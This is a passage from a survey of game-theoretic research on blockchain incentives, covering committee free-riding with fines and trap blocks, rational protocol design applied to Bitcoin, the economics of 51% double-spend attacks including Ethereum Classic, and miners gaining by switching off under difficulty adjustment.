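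In a committee of seven with a quorum of five and one Byzantine member, the chance is 1 in 6 and a loss of 12 coins is enough. So the result that validity is possible is correct, but it is much more reassuring for small committees than large ones.

*Committee-based Blockchains as Games Between Opportunistic players and Adversaries*, a later working paper by Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, lets the number of Byzantine members vary up to a known limit. The prescribed protocol, in which every member checks every block, is not an equilibrium, because any member can safely skip checking if all the others check. The paper proposes a protocol that assigns some members to check and others only to vote. It also explains that paying members to check doesn't work in this model, because nobody can observe whether a voter checked the block. In the Algorand model by Fooladgar and colleagues, the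 protocol can identify who did the work and pay only them.

The version published in 2024 by Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, *Committee-Based Blockchains as Games between Opportunistic Players and Adversaries*, adds slashing for members who voted for an invalid block that was accepted. Free-riding remains a problem when the protocol can slash only a limited amount.

### Fines and planted errors

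Reynouard and colleagues object that the 2020 equilibrium relies on knowing the exact number of Byzantine members. In the committee of 100, an eleventh Byzantine member could be enough to pass an invalid block, since 11 + 56 = 67. Their model adds altruistic members, who always check. Its payoffs are the same as in the 2020 model, except that voting costs nothing.

When nearly all members are altruistic, valid blocks pass and invalid ones fail whatever Hana does, so voting blindly saves her the cost of checking. Checking is worth its cost only if her own vote could let an invalid block through. With a quorum of *Q*, that requires exactly *Q* − 1 Byzantine members, or 66 in the committee of 100. But 34 Byzantine members can already stop every valid block from passing, and then nobody earns anything. Honest checking is therefore never an equilibrium in this committee.

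In general, it can be an equilibrium only if the quorum *Q* is at most (*n* + 1)/2 in a committee of *n* members. If the quorum must also be more than half the committee, this leaves only a bare majority in a committee with an odd number of members (the paper says even, but then (*n* + 1)/2 is not a whole number). Even then, it stops being an equilibrium if the number of Byzantine members changes by one.

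The authors propose two changes to the protocol. The first fines anyone who votes for an invalid block, whether or not the block passes. If the fine is 1,000 coins, the reward is 10 and a check costs 2, then checking pays as long as at least 0.2% of the members are Byzantine, which means one member in a committee of 100. But if no members are Byzantine, nobody proposes invalid blocks or pays the fine, and voting without checking is again the better choice.

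The second change makes sure there is always something to catch. The protocol occasionally gives a proposer a secret right to propose an invalid block as a trap. Afterwards, the proposer reveals the secret and collects the usual reward, and everyone who voted for the block pays the fine. Checking is better than voting blindly if the share of trap blocks exceeds

(reward + cost of a check) / fine.

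With these numbers that is 1.2%, or about one block in 83. With a larger fine, traps can be rarer, so they need not slow the ledger much. With both changes, honest checking is an equilibrium as long as there are too few Byzantine members to block valid blocks, which means at most 33 in the committee of 100. In the version published in 2025, Reynouard and colleagues state that honesty is then the unique globally stable equilibrium and that free-riding is never an equilibrium.

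The scheme has weak points when members can cooperate. Ten members could agree that one of them checks each block and tells the others, which saves each member 1.8 coins a block on average. A Byzantine member could then trick the rest into voting for an invalid block. The paper suggests paying part of the fine to whoever reports the offence, which gives each member a reason to betray the group. A traitor who collected the other nine members' fines in full would receive 9,000 coins, as much as the group would save that member over 5,000 blocks. The paper acknowledges that if members meet repeatedly, the group could shut the traitor out, and a patient member might prefer to stay loyal.

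Members might also try to police one another without fines by halting the chain for a few blocks whenever someone votes for an invalid block. In a paper on the same model, Reynouard and colleagues argue that this fails because Byzantine members could pose as free riders to trigger the punishment whenever they liked.

Neither fines nor traps remove the equilibrium in which rational members do nothing. If at least 35 of the 100 members are rational and all of them stay silent, at most 65 others vote, so one silent member returning can't bring the total to 67. The protocol can't sensibly fine silence in this model, because a silent member looks the same as an honest one whose connection has failed. Reynouard and colleagues suggest that proposers offer empty blocks once blocks stop passing. An empty block takes no work to check, so a member loses nothing by voting for it and earns the reward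 if enough others do the same.

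## Protocol designer against attacker: the analysis of Bitcoin

The tests so far ask whether a participant, or a group of them, would gain by deviating. Rational protocol design (RPD) starts instead from whoever writes the rules. Garay, Katz and colleagues (2013), in *Rational Protocol Design*, model security as a game between a designer, who chooses a protocol, and an attacker, who reads it and then decides how to attack. The honest parties run the protocol the designer gives them and are not players in the game.

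### The attack game

The designer chooses a protocol, then the attacker chooses an attack, which can include corrupting (taking over) some of the parties. Each moves only once. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the follower sees the leader's move before responding. The designer therefore has to look for the protocol whose worst attack does the least damage. A protocol and an attack form a stable pair if the attack is the attacker's best response to that protocol, and no other protocol would leave the designer better off once the attacker had responded to it. As usual in cryptography, negligible gains don't count.

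Suppose 100 companies want to know their average salary without showing each other their figures. They could all report to a trusted official, who announces only the average. In practice they have no such official and exchange encrypted messages instead. RPD measures how well a protocol replaces the official in four steps:

1. Describe the ideal goal, here the official who only announces the average.
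2. Describe a weakened official who also grants certain improper requests. One is to announce a false result. Another is to recompute the average with different figures from the corrupted companies, which reveals something about the others.
3. Give each improper request a score, the amount it is worth to the attacker. Corrupting a company has a negative score because it costs something.
4. For each attack on the real protocol, find a simulator. This is a program that deals only with the weakened official, yet produces results that nobody can tell apart from those of the real attack. The attacker's payoff is the total score of what the simulator had to do.

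A simulator could make improper requests that it doesn't need, and the attacker would then get credit for damage the attack never did. RPD therefore uses the simulator that gives the attacker the lowest score. The environment, meaning everything outside the protocol that supplies the inputs and sees the results, can also affect the score. Here RPD takes the environment that suits the attacker best, so that the result still holds if the attacker already knows something about the other companies. For a protocol Π and an attack *A*, the attacker's utility is

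*u*(Π, *A*) = max over environments [ min over simulators of E[score] ],

where

E[score] = γ₁ · Pr(*E*₁) + γ₂ · Pr(*E*₂) + …

Each *E* is an event such as a false result or a corruption, and each γ is the value of that event to the attacker. If no simulator can reproduce an attack, the attack's utility is infinite, because the protocol has failed in a way that the analyst didn't allow for.

A protocol is attack-payoff secure if the best attack on it earns no more than the best attack on the ideal official, apart from a negligible amount. Suppose corrupting a company costs 1 and learning something about the others is worth 40. Garay and colleagues show that there is a protocol that always gives the correct result and leaks nothing unless the attacker corrupts at least half the companies. A leak then costs at least 50, so the attacker's best reply is to corrupt nobody, even though nothing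 limits how many companies it could corrupt. (The result assumes that the attacker picks its targets at the start.)

RPD can also rank protocols when none is secure. Suppose two parties compute a result together, a leak and a false result are each worth 10 to the attacker, and corrupting a party costs 1. Garay and colleagues propose a protocol that randomly decides which party learns the result first. A corrupted party can exploit this only if it learns the result first, so the attacker's expected payoff is 10/2 − 1 = 4. For some functions, no protocol can give the attacker a lower expected payoff. Garay and colleagues call a protocol attack-payoff optimal if no other protocol gives the attacker less, and prove that a protocol is optimal exactly when choosing it is part of a stable pair of moves.

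A single attacker represents all parties who deviate from the protocol. This assumes that they cooperate fully, sharing all their information and never disputing the proceeds, which is the hardest case for the designer. The attacker can represent a mining pool, a hacker or a briber. It can also corrupt parties while the protocol is running, which covers participants who decide to deviate partway through.

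It also simplifies the mathematics. Cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power, and an equilibrium among many players with limited computing power is awkward to define. In RPD, only the programs that the two players choose have to run in reasonable time, and the players can take as long as they like to choose them. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) notes that no universally adopted model yet combines cryptography and game theory.

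### Bitcoin as an attack game

Badertscher and colleagues applied RPD to Bitcoin in 2018 to explain why nobody had broken it, although the big mining pools together held enough computing power to try. Their ideal goal is a ledger with a single chain that grows at a steady rate and contains a fair proportion of honest miners' blocks. The weakened ledger stores a tree instead of a chain. It lets the attacker start a fork at an earlier block and drops the requirements on growth and honest blocks.

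In the model, *n* miners make one guess each per round, and each guess finds a block with probability *p*. Messages arrive by the next round, and the mining difficulty never changes. The attacker gets nothing for a fork in itself. Its utility is

*R* · E[blocks] − *c* · E[guesses],

where *R* is the block reward multiplied by the exchange rate and *c* is the cost of a guess. A higher coin price therefore raises the utility of mining. A block counts only if it ends up in the ledger and the attacker already controlled the miner who found it.

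The designer's utility has the same form as the attacker's, but it is based on the honest miners' blocks and guesses and includes a penalty for lasting forks that outweighs any possible reward. The 2013 game was zero-sum, whereas here both sides can profit from mining, and an attack can hurt the honest miners without helping the attacker.

Badertscher and colleagues also define a stricter property, strong attack-payoff security. It requires that the attacker's best reply is to mine by the rules and publish every block as soon as it finds one. They allow the attacker one privilege, control of network delays, so its own blocks always arrive before anybody else's. They call this strategy passive, front-running mining.

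Without transaction fees, they prove, Bitcoin is strongly attack-payoff secure whatever the price of the coin and however much of the power the attacker holds. The core of the argument is short. An attacker that makes *Q* guesses finds *p* · *Q* blocks on average, whatever it does with them afterwards. A passive front-runner wins every tie, so all its blocks enter the chain and it earns

(*p* · *R* − *c*) · *Q*.

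No strategy with the same number of guesses can earn more. Holding back a block can only put its reward at risk.

Honest mining is only tied for best, though. An attacker with 60 of 100 machines can ignore everyone else's blocks and build only on its own. Its chain eventually becomes the longest, so it keeps all its blocks while the honest miners lose theirs. It earns exactly as much as it would by mining passively, so the theorem shows only that the attack is no more profitable. As with the coalition-safe test, the result doesn't apply to attackers who care about their share of all rewards, or to a system that adjusts the difficulty.

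### An attacker and a designer who stay away

If *p* · *R* is less than *c*, every guess loses money on average, so the attacker does best to make none and corrupts nobody. This counts as a passive strategy, which is why the theorem holds at any coin price. In this sense Bitcoin would be secure even if the coin were worthless, because the theorem assumes that honest miners keep mining and covers only the attacker's response.

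Badertscher and colleagues define incentive compatibility to cover the honest miners as well. It requires that passive mining be the attacker's best reply to the protocol, and that the protocol be the designer's best choice against a passive attacker. Azouvi and Hicks describe this informally as agents choosing to play instead of "staying at home".

The designer compares Bitcoin only with protocols that are compatible with its network, since researchers have already proposed designs that pay miners more fairly. Compatible protocols must never send out an invalid chain and must read the ledger from the longest valid one. An idle protocol, which never mines, meets both conditions. If *p* · *R* is less than *c*, honest miners lose money under Bitcoin but not under the idle protocol, so the designer prefers the idle one. Bitcoin is then strongly attack-payoff secure but not incentive compatible.

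Under stake-only rewards, an attacker could gain by abstaining. Suppose the attacker controls Clara from the earlier example, who makes 200 coins more by staying silent than by signing her blocks. Passive participation is then no longer the attacker's best reply, so strong attack-payoff security fails. Ordinary attack-payoff security could still hold, because the ledger works without her and the attacker would save the same 200 coins by keeping her silent on an ideal ledger.

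### Three break-even points

The theorems on incentive compatibility compare *R*, the value of a block, with three thresholds. The table gives these thresholds for *p* = 0.0001, *n* = 100 miners and *c* = 1.

| Condition | Threshold for *R* | What the theorem concludes |
|---|---|---|
| *R* < *c* / *p* | 10,000 | Bitcoin is not incentive compatible |
| *R* > *c* / (*p* · (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)) | about 10,100 | Needed for the proof that it is |
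| *R* > *n* · *c* / *p* | 1,000,000 | Also needed for that proof |

A block takes 10,000 guesses on average, so mining can't be profitable if a block is worth less than the cost of 10,000 guesses. The threshold is slightly higher, at 10,100, because when two miners find a block in the same round, only one of the blocks can stay in the chain. The chance that none of the other 99 miners finds a block in a given round is 0.9999^99, or about 99%, and dividing 10,000 by this gives 10,100. In the slides for their 2018 talk, Badertscher and colleagues describe this threshold as the expected cost of mining until you are the only one to find a block.

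The same number is the threshold above which the honest miners, as a group, do best with every machine running. The hundredth miner adds a block to the chain only if it finds one and nobody else does. That chance is worth 0.0001 × 0.99 × *R* a round and costs 1, so running the miner is profitable when *R* is above 10,100.

When *R* is between 10,000 and 10,100, the group does better if some of its members don't mine. At *R* = 10,060 with no attacker, 100 miners make a joint profit of 0.10 a round, while 60 miners make 0.18. A designer would therefore prefer a protocol in which about 40 of the 100 don't mine. But each miner still makes a tiny profit when all 100 mine, so none of them wants to be among the 40. Incentive compatibility applies to the honest miners as a group, and what is best for the group needn't be what each miner would choose.

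The third threshold is much harder to justify. A round of guesses costs all the miners *n* · *c*, or 100, and one miner expects to earn *p* · *R* from its guess. The condition therefore requires one miner's expected revenue to cover everyone's costs. By the calculation for the hundredth miner, honest miners should all take part once *R* reaches 10,100, and their decision doesn't change at 1,000,000. The higher threshold appears to come from the method of proof. Badertscher and colleagues say that their conditions aren't necessarily tight and leave the gap open.

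They also call the collision condition the stronger of the two, which is true only for very large *n*. With *p* = 0.0001, it becomes the stronger at about 117,000 miners, when the network would find nearly 12 blocks every round. Bitcoin's rate is far lower, at about one block every ten minutes.

By the estimates in the first section, Bitcoin's new coins were worth 1.1 to 1.4 times the miners' cash costs in early 2026. In the example, this would put *R* between 11,000 and 14,000, above 10,100 but far below a million. Competition keeps *R* far below a million, because new miners would join long before a block was worth a hundred times what it cost to find. The published theorem therefore doesn't establish that Bitcoin is incentive compatible at realistic prices, although the simpler calculation suggests that it is, as long as the difficulty stays fixed.

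### Transaction fees

Miners also collect fees, which are meant to eventually replace Bitcoin's block reward. Fees complicate the analysis because blocks differ in value and a miner may know of transactions that others don't. Badertscher and colleagues cap the total reward from a block and then vary the supply of transactions.

If the environment can supply any number of transactions to anyone, Bitcoin remains strongly attack-payoff secure, and it is incentive compatible under the same conditions on the block reward as before. These conditions do not count transaction fees, so they fail once the block reward falls to zero.

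If every miner always has enough transactions to fill a block up to the limit, the limit takes the place of the block reward. With the numbers used above, the fee theorem requires a limit worth more than about 10,100, and the block reward can be zero. No miner has a reason to hide transactions or to fight over a particular block, since the next one is worth just as much.

The results no longer hold when transactions are scarce. Suppose there is no block reward, and the only pending transaction has a fee of 12,000. Only one miner, with 10 of the 100 machines, has received it. If the miner passes the transaction on, it has about a 10% chance of collecting the fee. If it keeps the transaction secret, it will eventually collect the fee. It therefore breaks the rule that miners should forward transactions, and strong attack-payoff security fails.

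An attacker with 60 machines can do more damage. If an honest miner has already collected the fee, building on that miner's block earns the attacker nothing. Mining a rival block with the same transaction earns 12,000, so the attacker has a reason to create a fork, and even ordinary attack-payoff security fails.

Badertscher and colleagues propose that the protocol fix the total amount a block can pay. When users offer more than that, the surplus transactions wait and their fees go to later blocks. The fixed amount shouldn't fall over time, and it has to be high enough to cover mining costs. This would smooth out differences in what blocks pay, but it needs a permanent queue of users willing to pay, because the rule can't create fees when demand is low.

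The paper presents the rational analysis as one of two arguments for Bitcoin's security. If most of the computing power is honest, the ordinary security proofs apply whatever the fees are. Without an honest majority, the ledger is still attack-payoff secure as long as the conditions on fees, rewards and costs hold.

### Paying for the same coin twice

The 2018 analysis assumes that miners are separate from users, so miners care only about a transaction's fee. This leaves out the best-known reason to attack a blockchain. An attacker can sell 100 coins to an exchange for $5,000, wait for the exchange to pay, and then publish a longer chain, mined in secret, that omits the sale. The attacker ends up with both the dollars and the coins. People call this a 51% attack, although any majority of the computing power is enough.

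*A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) deals with such links by modelling applications, the network and consensus as separate games and then combining them. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas (2021), in *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks*, stay with RPD and add one term to the attacker's utility:

*F* · Pr(fork).

Here *F* is the extra money that the attacker makes from a fork deep enough to undo a confirmed payment.

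Badertscher, Lu and Zikas prove that Bitcoin is still strongly attack-payoff secure however large the fixed amount *F* is, as long as mining is profitable. The attacker with 60 machines was indifferent between attacking and mining passively without *F*, so any positive *F* would seem to favour attacking. But the model doesn't limit how long a miner can run, so a passive miner can always make up the difference by running for longer. Suppose a block is worth 12,000, so that each guess makes an average profit of 0.2 and 60 machines make 12 a round. If *F* is a million, a passive miner earns as much as the attacker by running for about 83,000 more rounds.

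This comparison is misleading, because an attacker that forked the chain and then mined for just as long would still be a million ahead. Subtracting the cost of the attacker's machines doesn't fix this, since earnings over a long enough run outweigh any fixed sum. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas call the flaw unbounded incentives, and show that with such a utility every protocol is strongly attack-payoff secure, however badly it is designed. The proof assumes only that no attack earns more than a polynomial amount, which is true of all the utilities they consider.

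This flaw doesn't affect the 2018 theorem without fees, because the theorem's utility has no payoff for forking and the argument about blocks per guess doesn't involve comparing runs of different lengths. But the theorem gives no reason to think that a system is safe from double-spending.

If *F* instead grew faster than any polynomial, attacking would always be the best strategy, and the model couldn't explain why many blockchains have never suffered a 51% attack.

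### Limited horizons

Badertscher, Lu and Zikas instead let the block reward fall over time. The decline can represent inflation, or an attacker that doesn't plan to stay in the system for long. They say a utility has limited horizons if the reward never rises and eventually falls so low that mining loses money. From then on a passive miner does best to stop, which limits what honest mining can earn.

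Suppose the value of a block starts at 12,000 and falls by 1 each round. Mining stops being profitable after 2,000 rounds, when a block is worth 10,000, and by then each machine has made a profit of about 200. A passive miner with all 100 machines makes no more than 20,000, so an attacker does better by forking if the fork yields more than that.

The paper's theorem gives a sufficient condition for an attack to pay. Forking is better than any passive strategy if

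*F* > (most that passive mining can earn) − (mining profit during the attack) + (cost of acquiring the machines).

The published inequality subtracts the last term, but this must be a mistake, since it would make an attack more attractive as the machines became more expensive. The term disappears if the attacker rents the machines.

In the example, suppose an attacker rents 60 machines while 40 honest ones keep running, and payees wait for 6 blocks. The honest miners need about 1,500 rounds to add 6 blocks, and in that time the attacker secretly finds about 9. Blocks are then worth 10,500 each, so the attacker collects 94,500 after spending 90,000 on guesses, a mining profit of 4,500. Leaving luck aside, the attack pays if *F* is above 15,500, which is less than the value of two blocks.

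### Ethereum Classic

Badertscher, Lu and Zikas tested their model on Ethereum Classic, a smaller relative of Ethereum that kept proof of work. It suffered three 51% attacks in August 2020. The news site Forkast reported that the attackers behind the first two rented computing power through the marketplace NiceHash and double-spent over $7 million.

Using figures from February 2021, they assumed that renting a terahash per second (a trillion guesses every second) costs 1.96 bitcoin a day, or $98,000 at $50,000 per bitcoin. Honest mining with rented machines loses money at that price, so the best passive strategy is not to mine. An attack is then worthwhile if it makes any profit. In their calculations, it does once the attacker has a majority, but the profit shrinks as the attacker's share grows, because the rent rises.

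They also compared renting at a cheaper rate, based on $22,000 per bitcoin, with buying machines at $3,000 each and paying for electricity. An attacker who plans to stay for one week profits from forking with rented machines but not with bought ones. Over 40 weeks, buying is far more profitable. If one machine makes 435 million guesses a second, renting that much power costs about $19 a day, or $131 for a week and $5,250 for 40 weeks. Buying and running the machine costs about $3,030 for a week and $4,140 for 40 weeks.

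In the slides for their talk, Badertscher, Lu and Zikas show how the rent limits the length of an attack. Their prices are for 435 million guesses a second. The slides don't give the period each price covers, but dollars per second fits the paper's figures, so the table assumes that unit and converts the prices to dollars per day. The rent of $98,000 per terahash then corresponds to the $43 row.

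| Rent per day, rounded | Longest attack that could still be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $9 | 24 days |
| $17 | 10.5 days |
| $26 | 4.3 days |
| $35 | 3.2 days |
| $43 | 2.6 days |
| $52 | 2.1 days |

Badertscher, Lu and Zikas conclude that their predictions match reality. The match is only a weak test of the model, because *F* is an input, and a large enough *F* makes an attack worthwhile on any system of this kind. The calculation shows that the attacks on Ethereum Classic could have been profitable at plausible prices, but not that the model could have identified Ethereum Classic as a target in advance.

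### Waiting longer for confirmation

A payee can make an attack more expensive by waiting for more blocks, because the attacker must then mine its secret chain for longer. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas calculate how long the wait must be to deter every attacker with a given utility, even one that holds a majority of the computing power.

The analysis starts from the attacker's budget, the number of guesses it makes beyond what the honest-majority condition allows. If all miners together make 100 guesses a round and the attacker makes 51 of them, it uses roughly 1 unit of budget in that round. Earlier research had shown that once the attacker is back below the honest-majority limit, honest miners on a proof-of-work chain agree on the older blocks again after a delay that grows with the budget. A cap on the budget therefore also caps the number of blocks an attacker can undo.

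Limited horizons supply that limit. After mining stops being profitable, each further round of an attack adds to the losses, until *F* no longer covers them. The protocol is attack-payoff secure if

confirmation wait > ℓ + *W*,

where ℓ is the wait that is sufficient when most miners are honest. *W* is the largest number of blocks that could appear while the chain is in disarray, taken over all the attacks that could earn more than passive mining.

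In a simplified calculation for the earlier example, *F* is 50,000 and an attacker rents 51 machines against 49 honest ones. Even if the attacker received the full value of each block as soon as it found it, the attack would be worse than passive mining after about 5,970 rounds. The honest miners add about 29 blocks in that time, so a wait of 30 blocks would deter the attacker, compared with the 6 blocks assumed before. If *F* were ten times larger, the wait would have to be about 82 blocks.

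The payee therefore needs an upper limit on *F*, and the size of its own payment doesn't provide one, because an attacker can cheat several exchanges with the same fork. *F* is then the sum of all the payments the fork reverses. The theorem leaves some constants unspecified, so it doesn't directly give a number of blocks for a real system. The slides list practical implementation as future work.

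The longer wait gives ordinary attack-payoff security but not the strong kind. A front-running attacker delays other miners' messages, which slows the growth of the chain. Under limited horizons, the attacker's own rewards then arrive later, when they are worth less. It may therefore do better by not delaying anyone, in which case its best reply is no longer the strategy that the strong definition requires.

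An attacker with less than half the mining power spends no budget, so only ℓ protects the payee against it. *Majority is Not Required* (2023) analyses double-spending by such an attacker as a game with a round for every block that miners find, rather than one move each for designer and attacker.

The 2021 analysis considers only the attacker's utility and assumes that all miners together always make at least some minimum number of guesses per round. In the example, honest miners with the attacker's costs would also lose money after round 2,000, and by the 2018 theorem the designer would then prefer them to stop. The two results are consistent if the falling reward reflects only the attacker's impatience, or if honest miners own their machines and pay less per guess than an attacker who rents. But if the coin is losing value for everyone, honest miners have the same reason to leave as the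 attacker, and the longer wait gives no protection because the chain that the attacker has to outgrow hardly grows.

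## When miners gain by switching off

The theorems about Bitcoin in the previous section assume a fixed mining difficulty. Karakostas and colleagues also assume this when they prove that proof of work with block-proportional rewards is compliant for parties who care about reward. At a fixed difficulty, a miner gains by leaving only if mining loses money. Real systems adjust the difficulty, which gives a miner another reason to leave for a while, because its absence makes mining easier when it returns.

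### One period off, one period on

Bitcoin resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which take about two weeks at ten minutes a block. The software measures how long those blocks actually took. If they took a third longer than two weeks, it makes each guess a third more likely to succeed, and if they took less than two weeks, it makes success less likely. It limits each change to a factor of four. The rule works well if the machines that ran in the last period also run in the next one.

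Suppose Ines owns 25% of all computing power and everyone else always mines at full power. She switches all her machines off for one period, on for the next, and keeps alternating. Let a normal period last 1 unit of time and its blocks earn a total reward of 1.

- While she is off, finding 2,016 blocks takes as many guesses as before, but only 75% of the machines are making them. The period lasts 1/0.75 = 1.33.
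- When she returns, the software has cut the number of guesses needed by a quarter, and all the machines are running. The period lasts 0.75.

Over a cycle of 2.08 units of time, Ines earns 25% of one period's reward and pays for electricity for 0.75 units of time. Let *e* be the share of her revenue that goes on electricity when she mines constantly. Her average profit per unit of time is

constant mining: 0.25 · (1 − *e*)

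alternating: (0.25 − 0.75 · 0.25 · *e*) / 2.08 = 0.12 − 0.09 · *e*.

Alternating is better when *e* is above 81.25%. At 90%, her profit is 0.039, compared with 0.025 for constant mining. Alternating cuts her revenue to 48% of what she would get from constant mining, but it cuts her electricity bill to 36%.

The other miners do even better. They share the whole reward of the long period and three-quarters of the reward of the short one, and their costs per unit of time don't change. The table shows the average profit per unit of computing power when electricity costs 90% of revenue.

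| | All mine constantly | Ines alternates |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.10 | 0.156 |
| Everyone else | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Easier mining benefits all miners, but Ines has to give up mining during the long period to bring it about. Each miner would therefore prefer that someone else switch off.

Goren and Spiegelman (2019), in *Mind the Mining*, call this strategy smart mining. In their model, competition has pushed miners' profits down to zero, so revenue just covers electricity and fixed costs such as equipment. If a miner has a share *x* of the computing power and fixed costs are a share *y* of its total costs, alternating beats constant mining when

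*x* · (1 − *x*) > *y*.

For Ines the left side is 0.1875, which gives the same 81.25% threshold for electricity. They also consider smarter mining, in which a miner switches off only some machines in every second period. If the idle machines make up a share *d* of the network, their profit formula is positive whenever *x* · (1 − *d*) > *y*. A miner can therefore gain by making *d* small enough whenever its share of the power exceeds the share of fixed costs in its total costs.

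| Share of computing power | Electricity share above which switching everything off pays | Electricity share above which switching off a few machines pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| 12% | 89.4% | 88% |
| 25% | 81.25% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |

The same strategy makes the ledger easier to attack. While Ines is off, an attacker needs only a little over 37.5% of the total computing power to have more than the honest miners still running. In Goren and Spiegelman's example, the absence of a miner with 20% of the power lowers the requirement to 41%.

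### What the example assumes

Ines can stop and restart for free. At 90%, alternating brings her an extra 0.029 of a period's reward in each cycle. With 3.125 new bitcoin per block, that is about 184 bitcoin every 29 days, so alternating would still pay unless stopping and restarting cost her more than that. The type of electricity contract matters more. If she has to pay for a fixed amount of power whether or not she uses it, she saves nothing by switching off.

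The example also leaves out the cost of equipment, which Ines has already paid. But that cost limits *e*, because miners can stay in business only if their revenue covers equipment as well as electricity. In the same year as Goren and Spiegelman's paper, Fiat, Karlin and colleagues cited estimates that electricity took more than 90% of mining revenue. Kılıç and Akar (2026), in *Capital Costs Protect the Network*, put it at about 60% for July to October 2026. At 60%, no miner with less than half of the mining power gains by switching everything off, and a miner needs over 40% of the mining power to gain by switching off only a few machines.

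An owner deciding whether to idle one machine needs to know that machine's electricity share, not just the average. If the average is 60%, a machine that uses 50% more electricity per guess has a share of 90%, and Ines would gain by idling it in every second period. The average can also change quickly. In Kılıç and Akar's data, a petahash per second (a thousand trillion guesses every second) earned $35.80 a day and used $21 to $22 of electricity. According to Belov's headline in December, hashprice, which miners usually quote in the same unit, was below $20. At that level the average machine in Kılıç and Akar's estimate would lose money, and switching it off would pay without any strategy.

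Few owners have as large a share as Ines. Mining pools do, but their members decide for themselves when to run their machines. Riot Platforms (2025), a listed American mining company, reported producing 1,406 bitcoin in the third quarter of 2025, about 3.4% of all new coins. A company of that size gains from alternating only on machines whose electricity costs almost as much as they earn. So for most owners, the difficulty rule hardly changes the ordinary break-even calculation.

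The remaining assumption is that the other miners keep mining as before. Suppose a second miner with 25% of the power considers switching off in the same periods as Ines. It would earn 0.1 − 0.05 · *e* by joining her and 0.28 − 0.25 · *e* by mining constantly while she alternates, so joining pays only if *e* is above 90%. If it joins, half of the network is off in every second period, and an attacker needs only about a quarter of the total power.

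Newcomers make the problem worse, as Goren and Spiegelman point out. They join in the short periods, when guesses earn more, and the software then makes the next long period harder. If newcomers add 12 machines for every 100 existing ones in the short periods, a guess in the long periods earns 1/1.12, or 89%, of its normal revenue. If electricity costs 90% of normal revenue, the constant miners lose money in those periods and have a reason to leave too. *Selfish Mining Attacks Exacerbated by Elastic Hash Supply* (2021) found that Bitcoin's total computing power does respond to revenue per guess, so it's unrealistic to assume that other miners won't react.

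### Energy equilibria

*Energy Equilibria in Proof-of-Work Mining* (Fiat, Karlin and colleagues, 2019) studies several games in which all miners choose how much to mine. Each miner has its own electricity cost per guess and maximises revenue minus electricity cost per unit of time. Equipment is free in these games.

In the smallest game, two identical miners each own half of the machines and play for two periods. In the second period both run at full power, since there is no later period in which they could benefit from holding back. In the first period both run at full power only if electricity would then cost no more than half of their revenue. If it would cost 90%, each runs only about 52% of its machines in the first period and makes a profit of 0.129 per unit of time, compared with 0.05 if both always ran everything. They don't need an agreement to do this, because neither would gain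 by running more machines.

In the second game, any number of miners each choose one level of power and never change it. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which miners with high costs abstain. If the two miners with the lowest costs pay 1 and 1.2 per guess, a third takes part only if it pays less than 2.2, the sum of the two. If *n* identical miners take part, they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of their revenue on electricity. Ten miners would spend 90% of it and each keep 1% of the total reward. If they could all commit to mining very little, each would keep almost 10%, because the puzzles would become very easy.

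Fiat and colleagues prove that when miners can change their power from one period to the next, there is no equilibrium in which more than 4(1 + γ)²/γ miners take part in every period, if one small miner has enough spare machines, where γ measures the spare capacity. With γ = 0.3, the limit is about 23 miners, and the small miner normally uses less than 4.5% of the network's power but could expand to more than 30% of what all the others use together. They show that this miner would do better to run at high power in every second period and switch off in between.

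Someone who had to buy those machines wouldn't leave most of them idle, so the theorem fits a setting where equipment is nearly free. Fiat and colleagues also leave open what would happen instead. Miners might switch on and off in a regular or irregular pattern, or randomise.

Suppose one miner has unlimited machines and all the others mine at a constant rate. To find this miner's best response, let *z* be what the others' guesses would cost at this miner's own electricity price, as a share of the total reward.

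| *z* | Best response |
|---|---|
| up to 0.43 | mine at a constant rate |
| 0.43 to 1 | mine only in every second period |
| above 1 | never mine |

This result depends on a conjecture that the best response repeats every two periods, which Fiat and colleagues' experiments support but they couldn't prove. With two identical miners, *z* is 0.25 and constant mining is an equilibrium, but with three, *z* is 0.444, just over the limit, so it isn't. But in the middle row, the miner runs 1.41 times as much power as everyone else combined whenever it is on. That is 59% of the network, enough to rewrite the ledger, and Fiat and colleagues say they generally don't consider miners with more than half of the power. The separate calculation above applies to a miner with limited machines, like Ines.

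### Mining another coin in the meantime

Goren and Spiegelman add that a miner could use its idle periods to mine another coin. This removes the cost of switching off. *Profit lag and alternate network mining* (2020) studies a miner who does this. Suppose Ines spends the long periods on a coin that pays as much per guess as Bitcoin normally does. She then earns the normal rate in the long periods and a third more in the short ones, as do the miners who never left. Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *Incentive Attacks in BTC*, likewise prove that when a miner switches between Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, a smaller currency with the same puzzle, Bitcoin's loyal miners gain as much per unit of computing power as the one who switches. The gain no longer requires high electricity costs, since the machines never stop.

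Doger and Ulukus report that miners do switch between these two coins and that the smaller coin is harmed most. *Unstable Throughput* (Ilie, Werner and colleagues, 2020) found that Bitcoin Cash's difficulty rule had produced cycles in the time between blocks. Miners joined when mining was easy and left once the rule had made it hard, and the rule then made it easy again. In the paper's simulations, a rule that gave gradually less weight to older blocks removed the severe swings. Fiat and colleagues had also suggested a smoother adjustment, but left open whether it would restore stable equilibria.

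### Waiting for fees

Miners may also pause for a few minutes after every block. Bitcoin's block subsidy, paid in newly created coins, does not depend on when a miner finds the block. Fees accumulate as users send transactions, and each new block removes the best-paying transactions from the queue. If miners earned only fees, the next block might at first be worth less than the electricity needed to find it. Researchers call the resulting pause a mining gap.

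Kılıç and Akar estimate that in mid-2026 a new block could collect about 0.0045 bitcoin in fees immediately and about 0.0015 more for each minute since the last block. Suppose the subsidy has ended and finding a block takes electricity worth 0.0122 bitcoin on average. Mining then loses money for the first five minutes after each block, so miners wait. The difficulty rule still keeps blocks ten minutes apart on average, so the puzzle becomes easy enough for miners to find a block in an average of five minutes once they start. An attacker trying to reverse a payment can mine for the full ten minutes without waiting for fees, and can therefore outpace the honest miners with just over a third of the total computing power.

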